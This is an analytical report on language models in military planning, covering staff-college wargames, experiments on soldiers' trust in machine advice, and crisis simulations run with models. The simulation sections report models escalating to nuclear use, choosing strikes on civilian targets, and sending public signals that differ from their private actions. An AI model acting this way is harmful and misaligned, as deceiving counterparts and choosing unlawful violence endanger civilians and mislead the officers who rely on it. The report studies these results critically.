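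Another wargame at the college shows how a staff can give up a doubt too easily. According to Small Wars Journal, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down an enemy force of more than five. The model left the friendly side with 75 percent of its strength and the enemy with 40 percent, which the staff thought too optimistic. When questioned, the model attributed the result to strong air and artillery support. The staff reran the turn with weaker support:

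| Air support | Artillery | Friendly strength left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Marginal | Effective | 70% |
| Effective | Marginal | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The staff officers doubted the result when they saw it, but after a persuasive explanation and a few more runs of the same model, they concluded that its logic had been sound and that they had underestimated the support. Because all four figures came from the same model, they show that it treated support consistently, not that 75 percent was realistic. A model biased toward the friendly side throughout could have produced the same pattern. There was some reason to suspect this bias, because in the same wargame the model had favored the friendly side whenever the staff described its actions in detail. A calculation by hand from the loss tables would have been a better check.

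The War College divided the work differently in a game about an invasion of Taiwan. According to War Room, the college's online journal, the faculty decided the outcome of large battles and a model then wrote the detailed loss reports. Instructors had to correct occasional hallucinations, but the most important judgments came from people the students could question.

A model had an even larger role in a two-week practicum at the Command and General Staff College. *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes how 61 students acted as a division staff while a model helped stand in for the corps headquarters above them. The only person available for that job was a medical service officer with little experience of targeting or intelligence collection. The model supplied enemy reports, new intelligence questions and news of the neighboring divisions. This solved a staffing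 problem and tested whether a model could keep an exercise supplied with events, but it did not test the model's ability to plan.

In earlier years, the summaries from higher headquarters had rarely exceeded three pages, but the model's averaged 20. The organizers also fed its summaries back into the system, and by the third day the model was predicting enemy moves five days ahead. An early mistake could therefore be treated later as established fact. Thad Weist, the instructor who wrote the account, warns that such products may be "voluminous but shallow." Long guidance also fits poorly with mission command, because subordinates who have to search 20 pages for the commander's intent are less likely to remember it when the plan fails.

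### What happens to the staff's own understanding

Wilcox and Pfaff recall Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. The officers who used CADET struggled with a matrix they had not worked out themselves. A language model can cause the same problem throughout the planning process, because it can also draft the mission analysis and the courses of action.

Wilcox and Metcalf want staff officers to "own" the plan, since a person will have to brief it and answer for the consequences. They advise users to stop and work without the model as soon as it weakens their grasp of the plan. They also doubt that current models justify reorganizing staffs around automated agents. Their advice to stop is sensible but hard to follow, because a clearly written plan can make readers think they understand it better than they do.

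Repeated use could also affect officers' skills. Augier and Porchia, in *AI in Military Education*, borrow three terms from medicine: deskilling is losing a skill, mis-skilling is learning bad habits from the software, and never-skilling is failing to acquire the skill. Never-skilling is a particular risk at a staff college. A major who has always had a model list the implied tasks may never learn that an order to "seize a crossing" also means keeping it usable for a whole division. Augier and Porchia mainly cite evidence from civilian education and medicine, which gives reason for concern but does not show how much skill officers would lose.

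Noll and McConnell report a more encouraging experience. When their students disagreed with Claude, they made it defend its assessment or had to show why it was wrong. Noll and McConnell believe this gave the students a deeper understanding of the situation. Arguing with a model probably teaches more than copying from it, but the students had no intelligence officer to argue with, and nobody tested afterward what they had learned.

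Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* acknowledges that there is "too little comparative evidence" about such tools, although the company sells one. It proposes that every major wargame using AI should compare staffs with and without agents on planning speed, the quality of their courses of action, how well they identify risks, and performance under pressure. To test understanding as well, the organizers could switch off the model halfway through, announce a change such as a flooded ford, and time how long each staff takes to produce a workable new plan. If the staffs that had used the model were much slower, commanders would have to weigh the hours it had saved against the risk of losing access to it in battle.

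## Experiments on whether soldiers accept machine advice

In the War College's game about the Pacific, one player deferred to the software even after the team had seen that its plan would fail. One case can't show how often soldiers do this, or whether they more often reject good advice. Researchers can measure both by giving many people advice that is sometimes wrong and recording who follows it. Teams in the United States, Israel and Australia have run experiments on machine advice with cadets and soldiers, though all the experiments were about targets, not plans.

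### Two mistakes behind one acceptance rate

Suppose software recommends 100 targets to the brigade's artillery officer on the night of the river crossing. Ninety are enemy guns and ten are something else, such as farm trucks under tarpaulins. The officer can make two kinds of mistake, rejecting a real gun or accepting a truck, and the number of recommendations accepted depends on both:

accepted = 90 − right ones rejected + wrong ones accepted

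| Officer | Accepted | Right ones rejected | Wrong ones accepted | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every target correctly | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks 90 at random (on average) | 90 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Accepts only the most obvious guns | 70 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

If 90 percent of a machine's recommendations are right, a soldier who judges every one correctly will accept 90 percent of them, and so will a soldier who picks 90 percent at random. The acceptance rate gives only the difference between the number of wrong recommendations accepted and the number of right ones rejected. To count either kind of mistake, a researcher has to know which recommendations were right.

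One of the two mistakes may also be worse than the other. An officer who can't tell guns from trucks does best either to accept all 100 and hit ten trucks, or to reject all 100 and miss 90 guns. Rejecting everything is the better choice if hitting a truck is more than nine times as bad as missing a gun. So a low acceptance rate may come from distrust of the machine, or from a reasonable view of how bad each mistake would be.

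### The aircraft test at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin set the problems themselves, so they knew the right answers. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, whose graduates become Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age who had attended university and had taken the same test in a 2022 survey in nine countries.

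Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they had ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds, they then received advice and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an algorithm or a human analyst, and said either that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that testing was still under way. They decided at random whether the advice was right.

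Participants had already answered before they saw the advice, so a change afterwards was probably due to it. Kahn and colleagues counted changing an answer to match wrong advice as automation bias, and not changing it after correct advice as algorithm aversion. They used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| Easier rounds with advice from the algorithm | Public | Cadets |
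|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to match wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Did not change after right advice, as a share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Changed to match wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (statistical model) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Kahn and colleagues' other conclusion, that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups and about equally common in each, is doubtful. About half of the advice was right, so the 45 percent of all rounds counted as aversion is about 90 percent of the rounds with right advice. The cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, so in most of those rounds they probably had the right answer already. The count of "aversion" therefore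 seems to include people who already agreed with the algorithm.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of whether the advice helped. If exactly half of it was right, the public received right advice in 796 rounds and did not change their answer in 718 of them. They therefore changed to a right answer about 78 times, compared with 143 changes to a wrong one. The cadets changed to a right answer about 29 times and to a wrong one 20 times. The public would have done better to ignore the algorithm, while it made little difference for the cadets.

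The algorithm's advice was right half the time on a question with two possible answers, so it was no better than a coin toss, and ignoring it would have been sensible. Rejecting it was not algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because the algorithm was less reliable than the cadets. The cadets couldn't have known this from the description they were given, but they did pay attention to that description. They changed 8.5 percent of their answers when the adviser was described as fully tested and 4.6 percent when it was not. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person made almost no difference to them.

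Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is reasonable to listen more to a tested system. But in this experiment the "tested" adviser was right no more often than the other one. A manufacturer's unfounded claim about testing might sway officers just as much. (The overall rates are also uncertain. The paper's text has the cadets changing 6.5 percent of their answers, while its summary table has 14 percent.)

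It is unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public, but knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers controlled for group membership. The difference could also arise because West Point selects its students, or because the public sample answered three years earlier and in nine countries. A better test of training would randomly assign half of a class to take the course before showing the whole class the aircraft.

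### Strike decisions by Israeli soldiers

The experiments in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published in July, were closer to the work of a targeting cell than those in which cadets sorted pictures of aircraft. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting system and tested the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

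Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler almost certainly conducted the study. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* lists them as the leaders of a project in which military personnel assess intelligence on a target, supplied by either an AI system or human analysts. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment by all three that had the same results.

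Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians and their property. Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, although he warns against relying too much on a single study.

The wider gap at high collateral damage does not require any special fear of machines when lives are at stake. Suppose a soldier believes that human intelligence is right 95 percent of the time and the system 90 percent. If a wrong strike is c times as bad as a missed target, the soldier should approve a strike only when the chance of being right is above

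c ÷ (1 + c)

When a wrong strike is four times as bad, the threshold is 80 percent, and the soldier approves strikes from both sources. The threshold rises to about 92 percent when a wrong strike is 12 times as bad, and the soldier then approves only strikes based on human intelligence. The soldier trusts the system as much as before, but the slightly greater trust in human intelligence now affects the decision. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the system really is less reliable.

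Willingness to approve is an acceptance rate, so it has the same weakness as in the artillery example. Lower approval for the system shows that participants treated the two sources differently, but not that they rejected good targets. They may have been too quick to approve strikes based on human intelligence. The absence of automation bias here means only that participants did not favor the machine over the analysts, which is a narrower finding than at West Point. A soldier can approve fewer machine recommendations than human ones and still approve most of the machine's wrong ones.

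### What an explanation can do

The gap between the two sources disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security, the second experiment's scenarios showed three items of source data. Such features reduce aversion and lead to more thoughtful evaluation, according to the abstract. If this conclusion comes from comparing the second experiment with the first, differences between the two groups of participants could explain some of the change.

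Even if the explanations did raise acceptance, the decisions may not have improved. In the artillery example, suppose the officer accepts 80 of the 100 recommendations without any explanation. Two different explanations could both raise this to 90:

| | Accepted | Right ones rejected | Wrong ones accepted | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80 | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Persuasive explanation | 90 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
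| Explanation the officer can check | 90 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The persuasive explanation might be the statement that the object matches known artillery positions with 92 percent confidence. The software can attach that statement to a truck as easily as to a gun, and the officer who believes it hits eight trucks instead of two. An explanation the officer can check might be the radar track of a shell and a time-stamped photograph. If the photograph is three days old, the officer has a reason to reject that target but not the others.

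Earlier research supports this distinction. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the best safeguards against automation bias make people examine the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The source data in the Israeli experiment seem more like the kind people can check. To find out whether the data helped, the researchers would have to attach the same kind of data to both right and wrong recommendations and see whether participants accepted more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones.

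### When rejecting the machine means shooting

In the Israeli experiments, a soldier who distrusted the system held fire, but distrust can also lead a soldier to shoot. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers in Australia play the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which an unknown person approached friendly soldiers. The trainee clicked a mouse to shoot or left it alone to hold fire. Some clips had labels like those from object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

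Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly. The instructions had warned them that labels could be wrong, which may be why they relied on what they saw. This protected them from wrong labels, but they also gained little from right ones, even in clips where they needed help. In one series, the person carried either a rifle or a camera. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logit model, the trainees decided correctly in about 93 percent of the clearer clips with a rifle but only about 29 percent of those with a camera, and in the other camera clips they shot the person. With 81 participants the estimates are imprecise, so the experiment may have missed a moderate effect of the labels.

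A similar mistake may have contributed to a disaster in 1988, when the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment. The researchers use the case to argue that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias.

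The case shows that overriding a machine is not always the cautious choice. It is weaker evidence of aversion, because aversion depends on what the crew thought of the system. If they saw the correct reading and did not believe it, that was aversion, and training people to trust the system would help. If stress made them misread or overlook the reading, they might have fired even though they trusted the system completely, and a clearer display would help.

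### Reports of quick approval in war

The Israeli results seem to conflict with reports from the war in Gaza. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) recounts that +972 Magazine and Local Call interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers in 2024 about Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected members of armed groups. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each proposed target and described his role as "a stamp of approval." The officers said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people and that an internal check had found about one in ten identifications wrong.

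If those figures are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and one officer could have reviewed the whole list in 206 hours, or 26 working days. The Israeli military disputes the account. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and says being in it was not enough to make someone a lawful target. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and cite a later Washington Post investigation. They think the military's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

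Orders from commanders may explain why soldiers are skeptical in experiments but quick to approve targets in war. If commanders decide that a target list with 10 percent errors is good enough and order only a brief check, an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds is following the procedure. Kahn and colleagues make the same point about operating procedures that tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Experiments that test officers individually, without such orders, would miss this cause.

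Long use could also change how people behave. Participants at West Point saw ten aircraft, while an officer in a war may see hundreds of recommendations, most of them right, and learn of few of the mistakes because nobody inspects the ruins. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A soldier who starts out skeptical could therefore become careless after a month of good advice. An experiment to detect this would need many sessions with only occasional wrong recommendations.

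The pace of operations also limits how much an officer can check. Georgia Tech (2026) quotes The Washington Post's report that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their attack on Iran, partly thanks to AI. One person approving all those targets in that time would have had about 86 seconds for each, and ten people working around the clock would have had about 14 minutes. These figures apply only if all the targets were approved that day, and planners may well have approved many of them before the war began.

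Officers' aversion to machine advice does not keep the number of strikes down if the system produces enough targets. In an illustration by Shereshevsky, human analysts find 100 lawful targets in a year, while a system finds 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If officers approve 80 percent of the analysts' targets and only 40 percent of the system's, they approve 80 strikes from the analysts' list and 7,300 from the system's. Shereshevsky worries about this even if every target is lawful, because the laws of war allow attacks on such targets but do not require them, and a limited supply of targets used to be one reason for restraint.

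### From targets to plans

None of these experiments asked soldiers to judge a course of action. Aircraft are either friendly or enemy, and the cadets could check the wings and tail in seconds. To judge the ford plan, an officer has to check the fuel, the timing, the water depth and how the enemy's tanks are likely to react, and experienced officers may still disagree about whether the plan is good. The cadets' 8.3 percent therefore can't be used to estimate how often a staff would accept a flawed plan.

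Another difference is that the cadets gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, which protects against the kind of anchoring described in the staff exercises. A staff that starts by asking software for a draft has no answer of its own to compare it with. The experiments on strike approval are closer to this situation, because participants judged a proposal that someone else had made.

But a staff that rejects a plan, unlike a soldier who rejects a strike, still has to produce an alternative. Suppose the brigade's order is due at 19:00 and the software's plan arrives at 17:00. An officer who distrusts it at 17:10 may have time to make another by hand. By 18:40 the only alternative is to have no plan, and even an officer who dislikes machines may accept the software's. Soldiers who are averse to machine advice on strikes could therefore be much more willing to accept machine-made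 plans under a deadline.

Staffs can also accept part of a plan, which makes acceptance rates even harder to interpret. If a matrix of 500 entries has ten serious faults, an officer who leaves 98 percent of the entries unchanged may have corrected all ten faults, or may have changed ten sound entries and left every fault in place. Researchers could distinguish these cases by planting known faults in a plan and recording how many the officers find and how many sound entries they make worse. They could also test whether officers still distrust the machine when time is short by telling half of them that a staff wrote the plan and the other half that software did, and varying the time before the order is due.

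## Language models as decision-makers in simulated crises

In the experiments with cadets and soldiers, the researchers controlled the advice that participants saw. Other researchers have let language models make the decisions. They give a model the role of a national leader or adviser in an invented crisis, then measure how severe, lawful or consistent its choices are. Most of these crises are wars between states, far larger than a brigade's river crossing.

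### How a simulated crisis works

The model receives a prompt describing its role, the other countries and the events so far. The prompt usually includes a list of permitted actions, which may run from peace talks to nuclear attack. The model writes a short explanation and picks one or more actions. In longer simulations, a program or a second language model works out the consequences and adds them to the next prompt. Researchers score the severity of each action in advance, which lets them track whether the crisis is escalating.

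An early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), in which Rivera and colleagues had one model at a time play eight countries for 14 simulated days. Elbaum and Panter, who later repeated part of this design, describe it in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). The models chose from 27 actions, scored from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated early, and none later de-escalated the conflict. GPT-4-Base escalated the most. It was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it toward the higher-rated ones. All five models are now several generations old.

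Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) are more cautious in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, mentioning only different tendencies and different biases about how much aggression is appropriate. Their summary is probably safer to rely on, since Lamparth also worked on the original study.

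### Different answers to the same crisis

Shrivastava and colleagues used a similar crisis over Taiwan but gave the models no list of actions. Each of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had to recommend a course of action to the US president in its own words. The researchers collected 20 answers to the same prompt and compared every pair, 190 in all, using a program that estimates how similar two texts are in meaning:

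inconsistency = average over all pairs of (1 − similarity)

Identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones score about 1. To interpret scores in between, the researchers altered other texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average of 0.08, and rearranging sentences gave 0.17. Changing the meaning while keeping the wording as close as possible gave 0.37. The researchers treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in substance.

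All five models were inconsistent by this standard. GPT-4 varied the most, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini the least. But the score measures differences between texts, which may not match differences between decisions. Two answers that recommend talks through different organizations could score high, while "fire if they cross the line" and "fire before they cross the line" would probably score low.

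Part of the variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely next word. Shrivastava and colleagues ran the main test at 1.0, the default. They also tried a temperature of zero, at which the model always picks the most likely word, and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. For most models, rewording the prompt could change the answers more than random word choice did.

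A staff that asks a model once sees only one of the answers it might have given. Suppose the enemy's reserve tanks are parked in a village, and a brigade's staff asks a model whether to shell them before the river crossing. The staff sends the identical prompt ten times. The model recommends a strike three times and waiting seven times, with a page of sensible reasons each time. If its true rate of recommending a strike is 30 percent, two staffs that each ask once will get opposite advice in 42 percent of cases (2 × 0.3 × 0.7).

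An officer who already wants to strike can keep asking a language model until it recommends a strike. If each answer independently has a 30 percent chance of recommending one, the chance that at least one of five answers does so is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or 83 percent. If the commander sees only that answer, it looks like independent support for the officer's view.

Taking the majority of five answers would reduce the chance of being told to strike to about 16 percent. This makes the advice steadier, but the majority may still be wrong. Setting the temperature to zero might produce "wait" every time, which would hide how divided the answers had been. A small change in the wording of the prompt could then change the answer to "strike."

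Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of how often the model would recommend a strike. If it does so in three of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. A rate of 30 percent also doesn't mean that a strike has a 30 percent chance of being right. The staff will learn more by comparing the reasons. If the three answers in favor of a strike depend on the villagers having left, and the other seven don't, the staff knows to send a drone over the village before deciding.

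### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time.

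The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. The side with the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions' values, and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident, which raised the action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

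Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In nine games, the only time limit was a maximum of 40 turns. The other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which point the side with more territory won. The table's two win columns exclude games a model played against itself, but the other two columns include them.

| | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Actions that matched the signal | Most severe action chosen |
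|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 72% | Threat to strike cities |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 75% | Final warning before a strategic strike |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 50% | Full nuclear war |

Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for military targets on or near the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. This may be too high, because the figure covers every action with a value of 450 or more, and two of those actions are only threats. Payne counts three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so actual use may have occurred in as few as 17 of the 21 games, or 81 percent.

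Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action that the accident rule raised to full nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7 percent of actions.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games with and without a deadline. The average value of its actions was 78 without a deadline and 200 with one. All six of its wins in 12 games against other models came in games with a deadline, which would happen only about 3 percent of the time if the wins were spread at random among the 12. Payne suggests that training had made the model reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance.

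The deadline may not be the cause, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the prompt included a warning that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and the sentence "Success requires decisive nuclear action." In another, the prompt included a description of the coming overthrow of the government and an instruction that all options must be considered. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Running the same story with and without a deadline would separate them. Until someone does this, military staff should not assume that a model which seems restrained in a test without a deadline will stay restrained when it faces one.

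Payne also describes the models as spontaneously attempting deception. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of severity. In the middle range, which included the first use of nuclear weapons, its actions were more severe than its signals 70 percent of the time. But "spontaneous" is too strong, because the game's rules required a public signal and a separate private action every turn.

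Threats rarely made the other side back down. After 268 nuclear-level actions, the opponent chose a less severe action only 25 percent of the time. If a staff used one of these language models to play the enemy in a wargame, the officers might conclude that threats don't work, when they had only learned how one model responds to them.

### Strikes on civilian targets

Severity is a poor guide to whether an attack is lawful, since a large attack on an airbase may be legal and a small one on a clinic usually is not. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted Rivera and colleagues' simulation design to measure which targets models choose. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 simulations, ten in each of three regions. In every simulation, one model played all six invented countries for 14 turns, and each country could send messages and take up to three other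 actions a turn.

Half of the 30 actions on the list were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian ones such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" sites such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Under the principle of distinction in the laws of war, forces may attack only military objectives. A dual-use site can be a lawful target if it contributes to military action and destroying it gives a definite advantage, but the attacker must still weigh the expected harm to civilians. These laws bind people, not software, so Drinkall counts the choices that would be legally risky if an officer approved them.

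| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any civilian strike | about 67% | about 33% | about 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Llama and Gemini were the only pair of models that differed significantly in the number of civilian strikes. The models did not differ significantly on dual-use strikes, and the number of civilian strikes did not vary significantly by region.

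Compared with random choice, the models strongly avoided civilian targets and, to a lesser degree, dual-use ones. Each simulation had 252 choices (six countries taking three actions a turn for 14 turns), and a sixth of the listed actions were civilian strikes, so random choices would produce about 42 of them. But a military lawyer would compare the number of civilian strikes with zero, because the models had five military targets to choose from and the descriptions of the civilian strikes stated the harm they would cause.

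Drinkall's paper is inconsistent about the civilian targets, which weakens the count of unlawful choices. It lists a commercial airport among them in one place, but a school instead in another. An airport can become a lawful target if military aircraft use it, so some of the strikes might be less clearly illegal than one on a hospital.

Drinkall also estimated how many civilians each strike would kill, using the three deadliest recent incidents he found for each type of target. Strikes on civilian and dual-use targets averaged an estimated 28.4 deaths for Llama and 17.6 for Gemini. Because the estimates come from the worst cases, they are useful for comparing models but not for predicting casualties.

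Civilian strikes became more common as the simulations went on. At least one occurred in 2.5 percent of the first four turns and in 25.3 percent of the last five. Drinkall takes this as a warning about using models for planning over many rounds. But the models may have been responding to a worsening war, since six copies of the same model had been attacking one another for days. A researcher could separate these explanations by giving a fresh model the situation from day 12 as its first prompt.

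### How far the results depend on the set-up

Elbaum and Panter found that small changes to the set-up can have large effects. They used Mistral 7B, a small model, to repeat the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' experiment, and ran each version ten times.

| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
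| Model first writes about balancing its goals and the risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Model first writes about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

The additions were under 50 words in a prompt of about 1,800. The ten simulations contained about six nuclear actions in total with the original prompt and none with the de-escalation prompt. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But if a few dozen words can more than halve the score, a careless sentence might raise it just as easily. The researchers also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a country could have earned a low score by giving up something it should have defended.

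Payne's rules steer the models even more strongly. A concession has a lower value than any other action, so a side that concedes loses ground unless its opponent concedes at least as much. The models' refusal to concede is therefore a sensible way to play this game, and is weak evidence of what they would advise in a real crisis. Drinkall acknowledges that a list in which half the actions are strikes may have encouraged aggression. The percentages for nuclear use and civilian strikes should be read as results for these particular games.

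The differences between models are harder to attribute to the prompts and rules, because the models all faced the same ones. In Payne's scenario about a test of alliances, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns and went no further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. A 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini reached a threat to strike cities. These are single games, but the difference Drinkall found between Llama and Gemini comes from 30 simulations of each. Elbaum and Panter cite a much larger test by Jensen and colleagues, with 400 scenarios and seven models, in which a small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An armed force that replaces one model with another may therefore get different advice about the use of force, even if it changes nothing else.

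Another objection is that the models may treat the crisis as a game in which nobody dies. Payne's transcripts contain some evidence for this. Before one of its most severe choices, GPT-5.2 wrote, "we are currently losing on the only victory metric (territory)." A real leader would care about more than territory. Drinkall told the models to treat their decisions as if they had real consequences for human lives, but that doesn't guarantee they would act the same way in a real war. The objection has less force when a staff uses a model for wargaming, because the model is then playing a game, and its choices still influence which plan the officers prefer.

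Human players escalate too. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, Emery (2021) found that computer-assisted wargames can lead to more rational play but also to more nuclear use. Neither Payne nor Drinkall had people play the same scenarios, so their results can't show that models are more aggressive than officers would be. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but real leaders, unlike players in a game, have known that a mistake could kill millions of people, including themselves. The comparison by Lamparth and colleagues is better evidence on whether models are more aggressive than people, though they tested models from 2024 or earlier.

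Finally, a planning aid has far less authority than a head of state. A brigade can't start a nuclear war, and its commander and legal adviser can reject a target that the software suggests. Payne's escalation rates therefore have little bearing on whether a model can help plan a river crossing. The inconsistency found by Shrivastava and colleagues is more relevant, because their models were acting as advisers. The models' choice of civilian targets in Drinkall's study is also relevant, since planning aids may suggest targets, though a model suited to a brigade's orders might make such choices much less often.

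Even a rare mistake of this kind would matter, and a short trial is unlikely to find it. Suppose a model puts a hospital on the target list in one of every 100 requests. Ten test runs would miss the problem about 90 percent of the time (0.99<sup>10</sup>). To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, a staff would need about 300 runs with the model, prompt and settings it intends to use in the field.

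## Maven and Thunderforge, planning software in service

US forces already use a language model in war, inside the Maven Smart System (Maven), a platform built by Palantir for finding targets and arranging strikes on them. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), testimony to Congress by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, traces the platform to Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because analysts were spending 16-hour days watching drone video. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region or field, now use Maven, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), and its uses have spread to logistics, supply and budget data.

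### From sensor data to an approved strike

Suppose the division above the river brigade uses Maven to look for the enemy guns behind the hills. The platform puts satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, connected 179 data sources to Maven in 2024. A computer-vision model, trained to recognize objects in pictures, draws a yellow box around something that looks like a gun, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label.

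If the analyst confirms it, the staff adds the gun to its possible targets, drops those it may not lawfully attack and ranks the rest. Probasco (2024) describes these steps in *Building the Tech Coalition*, an account of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps helped develop Maven. The platform then ranks the aircraft, missiles and guns that could hit the target by distance, fuel and time to strike. An officer picks one and sends the request up the chain of command. After the strike, the staff uses the same sensors to assess the damage.

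Stanley has called this choice of weapon a "course of action," but it is much smaller than a brigade's COA and closer to the options in the DASH experiments. A division could have a perfect list of enemy guns and a missile for each and still have no plan for crossing the river.

None of these steps needs a language model. Palantir adds one through separate software that lets users ask questions in ordinary language, work on uploaded documents and build agents. An officer might ask which guns have moved in the past three nights. The language model would search the reports and the thousands of objects that the vision model has labeled, then answer in a paragraph. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the agency that analyzes satellite images, has said that language models can find such patterns, help interpret an enemy's intent and help develop courses of action.

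If the vision model mistakenly puts a box around a farm truck, an analyst who looks at the picture has a good chance of noticing. It is much harder to spot when the language model leaves out the one report saying that the guns have gone, an omission like those in *MA-Bench*.

CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigor or judgment, but its evidence concerns only speed and staff numbers. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) puts Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 percent, citing Defense Department data. At that level, the analyst's check is essential. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed that an algorithm did worse when the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. They could do this because they had time to compare the labels with what they saw themselves.

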